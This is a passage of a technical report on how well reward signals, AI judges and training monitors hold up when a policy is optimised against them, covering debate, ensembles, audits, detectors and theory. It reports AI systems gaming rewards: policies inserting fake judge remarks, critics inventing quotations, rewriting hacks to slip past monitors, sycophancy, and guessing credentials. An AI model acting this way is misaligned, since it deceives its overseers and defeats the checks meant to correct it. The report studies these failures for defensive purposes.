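Testers can use one batch of outputs for the three middle checks. If the starting policy writes 16 answers to each of 250 hard prompts, testers have 4,000 outputs, as many as Lyu and colleagues used to measure exposure, and can calculate best-of-n for n up to 16. Where an answer key or test program exists, checking the answers takes very little work. Where experts have to grade them, testers can begin with a few hundred and concentrate on those the signal scores highest.

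The benchmark should eliminate only clear failures. A cutoff at 0.75 agreement would have excluded Grok 4.20, which trained a good policy, and kept Qwen3 8B, which trained a bad one. If two signals score almost equally, it is better to keep both for the later checks.

The short training run is worth doing even for signals that pass every other check. The Qwen3 8B grader looked acceptable on fixed answers, but its training runs were poor or collapsed. With LFM2 and the smallest policy, answers were obviously shrinking by step 49. Signals that pass the short run still need a test as long as the planned training run.

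## Comparing changes meant to make a signal last longer

When a signal fails a training test, developers can change the signal and test it again. A change can help by raising the policy's peak quality, allowing more optimization pressure before the peak, or slowing the decline afterwards. A slower decline matters most when developers have no ground truth during training, because they cannot tell when the policy has passed its peak.

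Testers should compare curves at equal optimization pressure. Halving the learning rate may double the number of steps before quality peaks without improving the policy. A KL penalty had a similar effect in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where it kept the policy at an earlier point on the same curve.

| Change | Effect on peak quality | Effect on later decline | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
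| Train a critic to argue against each answer | About 2 points higher in one experiment | Much slower in that experiment | Limits on the critic |
| Make the judge answer first | No gain shown | Judge resisted being fooled | A judge that can solve the task |
| Combine several judges | No gain shown | Judges still fooled | Judges that make different errors |
| Collect fresh labels during training | Higher, with shrinking gains | Slower | Labels from a trusted source |
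| Penalize one known bias | Can fall | Depends on the remaining biases | Checks for other biases |

### Training a critic with the policy

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. It could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run.

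In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic, whose short critique the judge read before voting. The critic earned 1 − *r*, where *r* was the reward for the solution. A separate run rewarded correct answers directly, to show what a perfect signal could achieve.

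| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the peak was 4.67 points higher with the answer key than with the judge alone, and 2.11 points higher with debate. Debate therefore recovered 2.11/4.67, or 45%, of the gap.

That share is imprecise. The paper's intervals are compatible with anything from about 17% to 79%, and they are too narrow because they treat several answers to one problem as independent. The comparison used three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. The researchers also measured each run at its best point, which slightly favours debate, since a run that stays near its peak has more chances of a lucky measurement.

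The difference was clearer after the peak. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while both accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell. The policy learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

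Slower training may explain part of this. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held, which suggests that the difference is more than a delay. A baseline with the same low learning rate would be a better comparison.

Some simpler changes did not make the signal last longer. When the judge chose between two solutions, the policy exploited it faster than in the baseline, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and led to a faster decline. Preliminary debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, so Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the critic too. In the best-of-n study by Gould and colleagues, stronger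 critiques made no clear difference. These two results may be compatible, because under best-of-n the proposer never learns new tricks that a critic would have to adapt to.

### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer rebut the critic helped further. With both, training with the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critic but no rebuttal. Adding the rebuttal did not improve results with the normal judge.

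The critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. A rebuttal let the proposer contest such claims. The proposer did so with capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate without training, on programming and logic puzzles. In three of five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, but it didn't help in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can measure both conditions cheaply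 before a training run.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, but they may still be needed in training, because a critic may bluff much more after it has been rewarded for winning.

### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic that earns 1 − *r* benefits whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The researchers write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. The drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

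Instructions could not replace limits because the effect of instructions faded during training. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, when it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to argue against every solution.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which a Qwen3 policy with 30 billion parameters debated easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections, but the proposer's accuracy still rose. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because the Qwen3 policy could already solve most of the problems, so its trainers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and training methods.

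A judge can become less accurate and still provide a useful training signal. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 95% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 87.5% of the time. The critic then learns to argue against every solution, and acceptance falls to 45% for right solutions and 5% for wrong ones. The judge is now correct only 60% of the time, but a right solution still receives 0.40 more reward than a wrong one on average, so training can still improve the policy. However, the judge would be much less useful to developers who also rely on it to check finished work.

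Small image-classification experiments suggest that the benefit of an adversary also depends on how the judge was trained. The judge saw only 4 of an image's 36 squares, chosen by the agents. With a frozen judge, a single agent's answers became less accurate as it searched harder for favourable squares, while accuracy under debate stayed about the same. Once the experimenters trained the judge on squares that agents had selected, debate had no clear advantage. Developers should therefore compare debate with the simpler option of retraining the judge.

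*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, an estimator gives each a probability of being true, and the prover chooses which one to break down next. The process ends with a claim simple enough for a trusted model to check. In theory, this stops a dishonest prover from hiding an error in a part of the argument that is too hard to examine.

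Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories. They conclude that the agents exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour, but their measurements are better evidence that the prover hardly learned at all. In the main run, its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The prover updated only once every five iterations, or at most 20 times in a run of 100. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and many of the smaller claims had little to do with the original one. The experiment shows that this kind of debate is hard to train with small models, but it cannot show how long the signal would last when a policy is trained against it.

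### A judge that answers first

A change that takes fewer resources is to make the judge solve the problem before assessing the policy's answer. Zhou first told a 4-billion-parameter judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers from a policy trained to convince it. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

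This comparison used 128 problems. On all 1,319 test problems, Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

The method works because a judge that answers independently, and accepts only exact matches, can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on those problems.

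Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate could be at most 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers usually differ. Testers can use this limit to check whether a judge is working independently. The judge that Zhou told to recompute had a false positive rate ten times the limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdict.

Zhou also used this method as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts its true rate of accepting wrong answers below about 1%. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, but it was also nearly flat when Zhou rewarded correct answers, because this policy had little room to improve. The experiment shows that the policy didn't learn to fool the judge, but it doesn't show that the method raises a policy's peak accuracy.

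The main weakness of having the judge answer first is that it has to be able to solve the task. In Zhou's best-of-16 test on programming problems, answering first reduced the judge-truth gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

If a judge solves only 30% of a set of problems, the formula allows a false positive rate of up to 70%. The judge would also reject most correct answers to the problems it gets wrong. Because the reward depends on matching the judge's answer, a policy trained for long enough could learn to reproduce the judge's mistakes. The method is least useful for supervising a policy that is much more capable than its judge. It also requires answers that the judge can match exactly, which rules out essays and most research. Zhou suggests having the judge commit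 to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but did not try this.

### Combining several judges

An older idea is to train against an ensemble of reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed combining the models' scores with a cautious rule, such as using the lowest. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

An ensemble removes errors only to the extent that its members make different ones. Suppose each reward model's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average score of *k* models then has an error variance of

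σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

If ρ is 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. The remaining errors are those the models share, so a policy can keep exploiting them.

Zhou's panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only when the judges were unanimous. It accepted 44% of wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterwards, which was hardly stricter than the Llama judge alone. The panel also accepted only 64% of right answers after training, so its approval was weak evidence of correctness. The 55% comes from the most favourable of three runs, and the average was 65%.

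If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would still have accepted 47% of wrong answers after training (the product of their individual rates, 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918), because training had made the answers more convincing to each judge separately. Shared errors explain the rest of the panel's acceptance rate.

Zhou argues that changing the voting rule would not solve this. If every judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, then as a policy learns to write more plausible wrong answers, each judge accepts more of them. So does any panel that counts acceptances in an answer's favour, whether it requires a majority or a unanimous vote. Zhou assumes that plausibility is the only thing connecting the judges' verdicts. Real judges also have different weaknesses, so a panel might still slow a policy down.

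In Zhou's experiment, however, using the panel as the training reward did not prevent the problem. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A larger judge that was not used in the reward also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%. A policy trained to get answers accepted by three judges may learn errors that many other judges also accept.

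Developers who want a panel should therefore choose judges that check answers in different ways. For programming tasks, one judge could run the code while another reads it. A judge that solves the problem before reading the answer will probably help more than another judge that only reads the answer.

### Collecting fresh labels during training

A reward model makes more errors as the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on. Developers can respond by labelling some of the policy's new outputs, retraining the reward model and continuing to optimize the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a 70-million-parameter reward model, and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. A gold reward model with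 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and measured quality.

In the first round, quality collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, and the gold score became negative. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL. Peak quality rose with each round, mostly in the first three. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Keeping all the old labels worked best, but it gave the fourth reward model four times as many labels as the first, so part of the improvement probably came from the extra data. Quality also improved when Wolf and colleagues used only the newest 1,000 labels each time, which suggests that labels on the policy's current outputs are more useful than the same number on its original ones.

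There is also a reason to keep old labels besides having more data. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a reward model that learns to tell a student model's outputs from a teacher's. If the reward model trains only on the student's latest outputs, it can stop detecting earlier failures that the student can still produce. The paper proposes mixing stored older outputs into the reward model's training data.

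The starting policy for each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original policy and training it against the improved reward model. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. New labels can therefore fail to repair a policy that is already overoptimized, so developers should keep earlier checkpoints to restart from.

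Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little at this size. With reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles did better and came close to the results from keeping all the labels.

The models were very small. The gold reward model may also have been biased, but the experiment could not reveal this because the same model supplied the labels and measured quality. Fresh labels can correct a reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but not the raters' own mistakes. If an AI judge supplies the labels and the developers update it along with the policy, errors may go uncorrected altogether. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts. At least some of the new labels should therefore come from experts, an answer key or another source that training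 does not change.

### Removing one bias at a time

Once developers know that a reward model favours long answers, they can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that such a fix can make the policy worse in another way. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with an open reward model for 600 steps, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four runs at each of three values of λ.

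| Measure after training | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strong penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. Without the penalty, the policy's confidence and factual accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty is the likely cause.

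Lamparth and colleagues argue that the result arose because the reward model also favours confident answers. A policy that can no longer earn reward by writing at length can still earn it by sounding sure, and shorter answers leave less room to express doubt. The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the penalty may also have removed content that helped the policy answer correctly.

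Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of outputs can reliably distinguish a successful fix from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality. In their proof, a reward model and its correction give identical results on the fixed set in four cases that differ only in the starting policy. After optimization, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but acquires a new bias, and the other two get worse. The fixed set contains no information about which outputs each policy will move towards.

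They found the same problem when they retested a published correction for length bias. On a standard set of prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But under best-of-n, the corrected scores improved results for two reward models and worsened them for two others. On school mathematics, one reward model's selections became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

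None of the 30 published methods surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. The methods may still work. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes discouraging extreme scores by penalizing a reward model when its scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. With this penalty on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, policies wrote answers that were 40% shorter and won 7% more often on a public benchmark. These results are encouraging, but win rate and answer length cannot show whether the policies also became more overconfident or more inclined to agree with users.

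### Sizing the comparison

Testers can compare a remedy with the original signal by training one policy with each, using the same controls as in any other training test. They should measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

The comparison should also account for cost. Debate needs more training steps and extra model calls, and a developer might achieve more by spending the same money on a stronger judge. A run with that judge would show which is the better use of the budget.

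Detecting a small difference in peak quality requires many test problems. An 80% chance of distinguishing 73% accuracy from 75% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7,500 independent problems per policy. Testing both policies on the same problems reduces that number, but adding problems doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Differences in how much quality declines are often larger and easier to measure. If one policy has fallen to 60% by the end of training while the other is still at 75%, about 150 problems per policy are enough.

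## Watching the signal during a real training run

A real training run usually lasts longer, covers more tasks or starts from a newer model than the test before it, so developers need to keep checking the signal while they train.

During a real training run, teams usually can't get ground truth easily enough to plot true quality at every step, and the signal's own score looks good even when the signal is failing. Stopping a fraction of the way to the point where true quality peaked in an earlier test gives some protection, but only if the real peak is in roughly the same place. A change in the judge's behaviour can also be a warning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, the judge wrote shorter and shorter assessments, but a judge can fail without any such change.

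### The audit sample

An audit sample is a small set of outputs that developers draw at each checkpoint and grade with an expensive method, such as review by experts with plenty of time. They never use these grades as a reward. To measure the false positive rate, they have to include outputs that the signal rejected, because the rate is the share of all wrong outputs that the signal accepted.

The size of the sample depends on how small a change the developers want to detect. To distinguish a false positive rate of *p*₁ at one checkpoint from *p*₂ at another, each checkpoint needs about

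(1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

wrong outputs, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| Rise in false positive rate | Wrong outputs per checkpoint | Outputs to grade if 30% are wrong | Outputs to grade if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,840 | 12,800 | 38,400 |
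| 10% to 15% | 690 | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 670 | 2,000 |
| 10% to 30% | 62 | 210 | 620 |

At ten minutes per output, 2,300 outputs take about 380 hours of expert time. Few developers will spend that long at every checkpoint, so a realistic audit detects large failures and misses small ones. The time required also grows as the policy improves, because wrong outputs become rarer.

Developers can reduce this work in several ways. They can draw more of the sample from hard prompts, which yield more wrong outputs, although the result then applies only to those prompts. If they compare each checkpoint with a fixed limit of 10% instead of with another sample, 320 wrong outputs are enough to detect a rate of 15%. They can also look for a trend across checkpoints. If the rate rises steadily from 10% to 15% over 16 evenly spaced checkpoints, about 230 wrong outputs at each are enough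 to detect the rise by the end of the run.

Repeated testing produces false alarms. Fifteen independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 54% of the time, even if nothing has changed. After an alarm, developers should grade a second sample from the same checkpoint before concluding that the signal has failed.

### Choosing a checkpoint with the audit

Releasing the checkpoint that scores best in the audit puts some optimization pressure on the audit, just as selecting a policy by its gold score does. Suppose 16 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the developers grade 500 separate outputs from each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the best of the 16 will on average look 3.4 points better than it is. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint with one half of the audit and reporting its accuracy on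 the other half.

Splitting the audit doesn't help with errors that the auditors make consistently. If they tend to miss well-written mistakes, the best-looking checkpoint may be the one with the most well-written mistakes. Choosing among 16 checkpoints applies weak pressure compared with thousands of training updates, but the pressure adds up if the developers change the reward and train again after each audit.

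Anthropic warns in a 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that frequent adjustment against an evaluation can have a similar effect to training on it. Its developers therefore keep three sets of data apart. They do not train or tune against the first set, which includes the monitoring of training and use. When it reveals a problem, they build a separate, simple evaluation that recreates the problem and use that to compare fixes. They take the training data for the fix from a third source.

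Keeping a check out of the reward also takes care. In the same report, Anthropic describes a technical error that gave the reward code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Any monitor that reads this reasoning may have become less reliable as a result, and Anthropic does not know by how much.

### Training runs with a known bias

To find out how quickly a check would notice a failure, researchers need runs in which they know when the failure began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by adding a known bias to an AI judge. In rubric-based training, the judge scores each output against a list of written criteria. They added a second judge that looked only for one unwanted feature, and set

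reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy was trained with each bias on two datasets, one of medical questions and one of detailed instructions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit polite phrases on the instructions or the rigid format on the medical questions, probably because it rarely produced them there.

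The researchers dated the onset using two measures, the average difference between the reward and the rubric score and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature. The onset is the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, used the most common onset step as the reference, and reported the full range of onset steps.

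| Dataset and bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, polite phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 | no alert |
| Medical, specific words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 | no alert |
| Instructions, specific words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 | no alert |
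| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 | 332 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad outputs during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Features with low ratios took longer to spread, and the researchers suggest that ordinary training holds them back at first. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it gives developers a reason to watch features that are already more common in good outputs.

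Onset also depended on the size of the bias. For specific words on medical questions, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. A longer run can therefore expose weaker biases that a short test would miss.

Some failures also spread too fast for widely spaced audits. In the same setting with a bonus of 0.5, the share of outputs with the feature rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Audits every 100 steps could easily have found no sign of the feature at one checkpoint and found it in most outputs at the next.

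By construction, the difference between the reward and the rubric score is half the share of outputs that earn the bonus. The onset therefore marks when the feature became common, but does not by itself show that quality fell. The evidence of a decline comes from an instruction-following test, on which the policy improved from 31.7 to 33.3 when trained without the added bias but fell to 23.7 when trained with the self-praise bias. On Arena-Hard, where another AI model compares answers, the self-praise policy scored 10.5 and the original model 10.3, so a developer relying on that benchmark alone would have missed the decline.

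### How well automated detectors did

Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI models could find the onset from the training logs. The detectors saw the prompts, outputs, criteria and total reward, but not the bonus. The best was an agent built on Qwen3.5-plus that could choose which steps to read and run its own calculations. It noticed the problem in all six runs, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Four of the estimates fell within the reference range. A general coding agent with the same underlying model was off by 33 steps.

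A simpler monitor read three outputs, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 steps. It missed three of the six failures, and showing it the reward did not help. A single polite closing line looks harmless, so a detector has to compare early outputs with late ones to find the problem. The agent did this for about five cents per run.

These results probably overstate how well the agent would do in a live run. It searched each log after training had finished, when it could compare the start with the end, but a live monitor has to flag a problem before the late outputs exist. The biases also left patterns that are easy to count, which an error in a medical argument would not do.

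Every run in the comparison contained a failure, so the results don't include a false alarm rate. The researchers had two runs without a failure but reported no detector results for them. False alarms are a real possibility, since one coding agent placed the onset of an exploit 302 steps too early after mistaking longer answers for it.

Anthropic tested the monitors it uses in real training runs on a varied set of known reward hacks. The monitors caught about 90% of the hacks often enough to raise a severe alert. One hack they did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. Persuasive wrong answers are the main way AI judges fail under training, so such a monitor cannot replace an audit that checks answers against the truth.

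The monitors also depend on the policy not learning to avoid them. When Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite detected examples over as many as ten rounds, with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe alert. None did after a single rewrite. Anthropic considers the test with repeated rewrites unrealistically hard because Anthropic does not train against the monitors. The test would be much more realistic for a developer who added the monitor's verdict to the reward.

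### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a deployed system began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

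A new reward can do this without changing the old one. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.3 points on the main signal and gains 0.5 on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight above 0.6, the flattering answer gets a higher total reward.

The update generally did well in tests on fixed datasets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions.

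The user trial was a poor check on this reward because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on both the reward and the trial. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on the ratings.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

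OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Its account is strong evidence that the checks failed, but weaker evidence about which change caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new reward.

### What reports without a control group can show

Most later reports have the same limitation, although some include partial comparisons. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. They did so most often for users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everyone else.

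OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured outputs containing the words in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences between tasks can't explain this result because the outputs were for the same task, so it is good evidence that the reward had a bias.

Showing how far the bias spread is harder. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred. This is plausible, but another part of training could have raised both rates. Only a run without the reward could rule that out. By the time OpenAI found the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training and had picked up the habit too.

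Developers also report such problems in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that went against what the user wanted, disproportionately in training environments with exploitable graders. The model almost never put these considerations into words, so the researchers had to infer them from the network's internal activity. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that several leading models reasoned explicitly about the grader during training. Reading a policy's reasoning can therefore reveal an exploit, but finding nothing there is weak evidence that the signal is sound.

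In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 disclosed that some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related behaviour then appeared in tasks kept out of training. Anthropic checked all the computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future runs. Without a matching run that left out the faulty tasks, the card cannot show how much of the behaviour they caused. Better behaviour in the next model won't settle the question either, because much else will have changed.

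According to the same card, the model successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. These rates count only detected cheating and depend on how many exploitable tasks each model encountered. Detection can be slow. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months before a crash revealed the exploit.

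A trend within one run is also hard to interpret. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of one contributing habit, explaining away evidence that the systems were real. The habit did not become more common during training, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its training tasks do not directly reward it. But the tasks could still have rewarded the habit and kept it from fading. Anthropic has better evidence for a remedy, because adding more alignment tasks to the training mix reduced the habit on a separate test.

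Published comparisons of this kind are rare. Rogero reproduces one from the developers of Qwen, who plotted performance on a programming benchmark during training with and without a block on known reward hacks. The difference between the curves shows the block's effect, though the policy may still use hacks the block misses.

Developers who can't afford a second full run can instead return to a checkpoint saved before the suspected onset, continue training once with the doubtful reward and once without it, and audit both policies after a few hundred steps.

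## Deciding how much degradation is acceptable

An audit can show developers that a signal now accepts 40% of wrong outputs instead of 10%, but they still have to decide whether to keep using it. As of December 2026, no laboratory framework, safety case or technical standard appears to set a numerical limit on how far an oversight signal may degrade during training.

### Limits in published frameworks

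The nearest published numbers limit a model's behaviour and don't apply to the judges or reward models used in training. In its safety framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model could be dishonest 49% of the time and still meet the honesty limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post about an earlier xAI framework with the same limit, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

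The version in force since June 2026 contains neither number. xAI (2026) now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a margin of security and to base the final decision on an overall judgment of the evidence. This lets the company consider evidence that a single test would miss, but outsiders can't check whether a particular model meets the criteria.

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes an error rate, ε, but gives it no value. Its list of unsolved problems includes how low the systematic error in human judgments would have to be.

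### Demanding a guarantee

One response is to accept only signals that come with a proof. Training searches for a signal's errors, and nobody can list them all in advance, so the policy might find any that remain.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out how much such a guarantee would require. They call a signal hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean three equally important rooms. A signal that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable. A signal that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

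The robot's incomplete signal is safe only because the robot has a few fixed plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can also act at random, as language models do, an unhackable signal must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The proof is short if developers can mix policies by running the best one some share of the time and the worst one otherwise. Varying the share gives a mixture at every level in between. Any other policy matches one of these mixtures on the signal's score and one on true quality. If those are two different mixtures, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the signal is hackable.

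A signal that ranks every output correctly can still fail this test. Suppose three answers have true quality 0, 1 and 3, and the signal scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a score of 2 and a quality of 1. A policy that gives the best and worst answers half the time each averages 1.5 on both score and quality, so the signal gives the worse policy a higher score.

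This example also shows why the definition may be too demanding. The policy with the highest score always gives the best answer, so training to the end would do the developer no harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts every good policy that the signal underrates, even though training would rarely find one. They suggest that later work could ignore reversals below some tolerance. They also stress that a hackable signal does not always lead to hacking, and they advise limiting the optimization and validating the policy before deploying it.

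Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a weaker guarantee, a point at which to stop. They treat the signal and the true reward as two arrows in a space with one dimension for each action in each situation. The angle θ between the arrows is zero if the two rank all policies identically. Each training step moves the policy through this space. If the step makes an angle φ with the signal's arrow, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward's. The step therefore can't reduce true reward as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

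cos φ > sin θ.

The left side is the rate at which the score rises with distance, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate. A developer who knows that θ is at most 30 degrees should stop when this fraction falls below 0.5, because sin 30° is 0.5.

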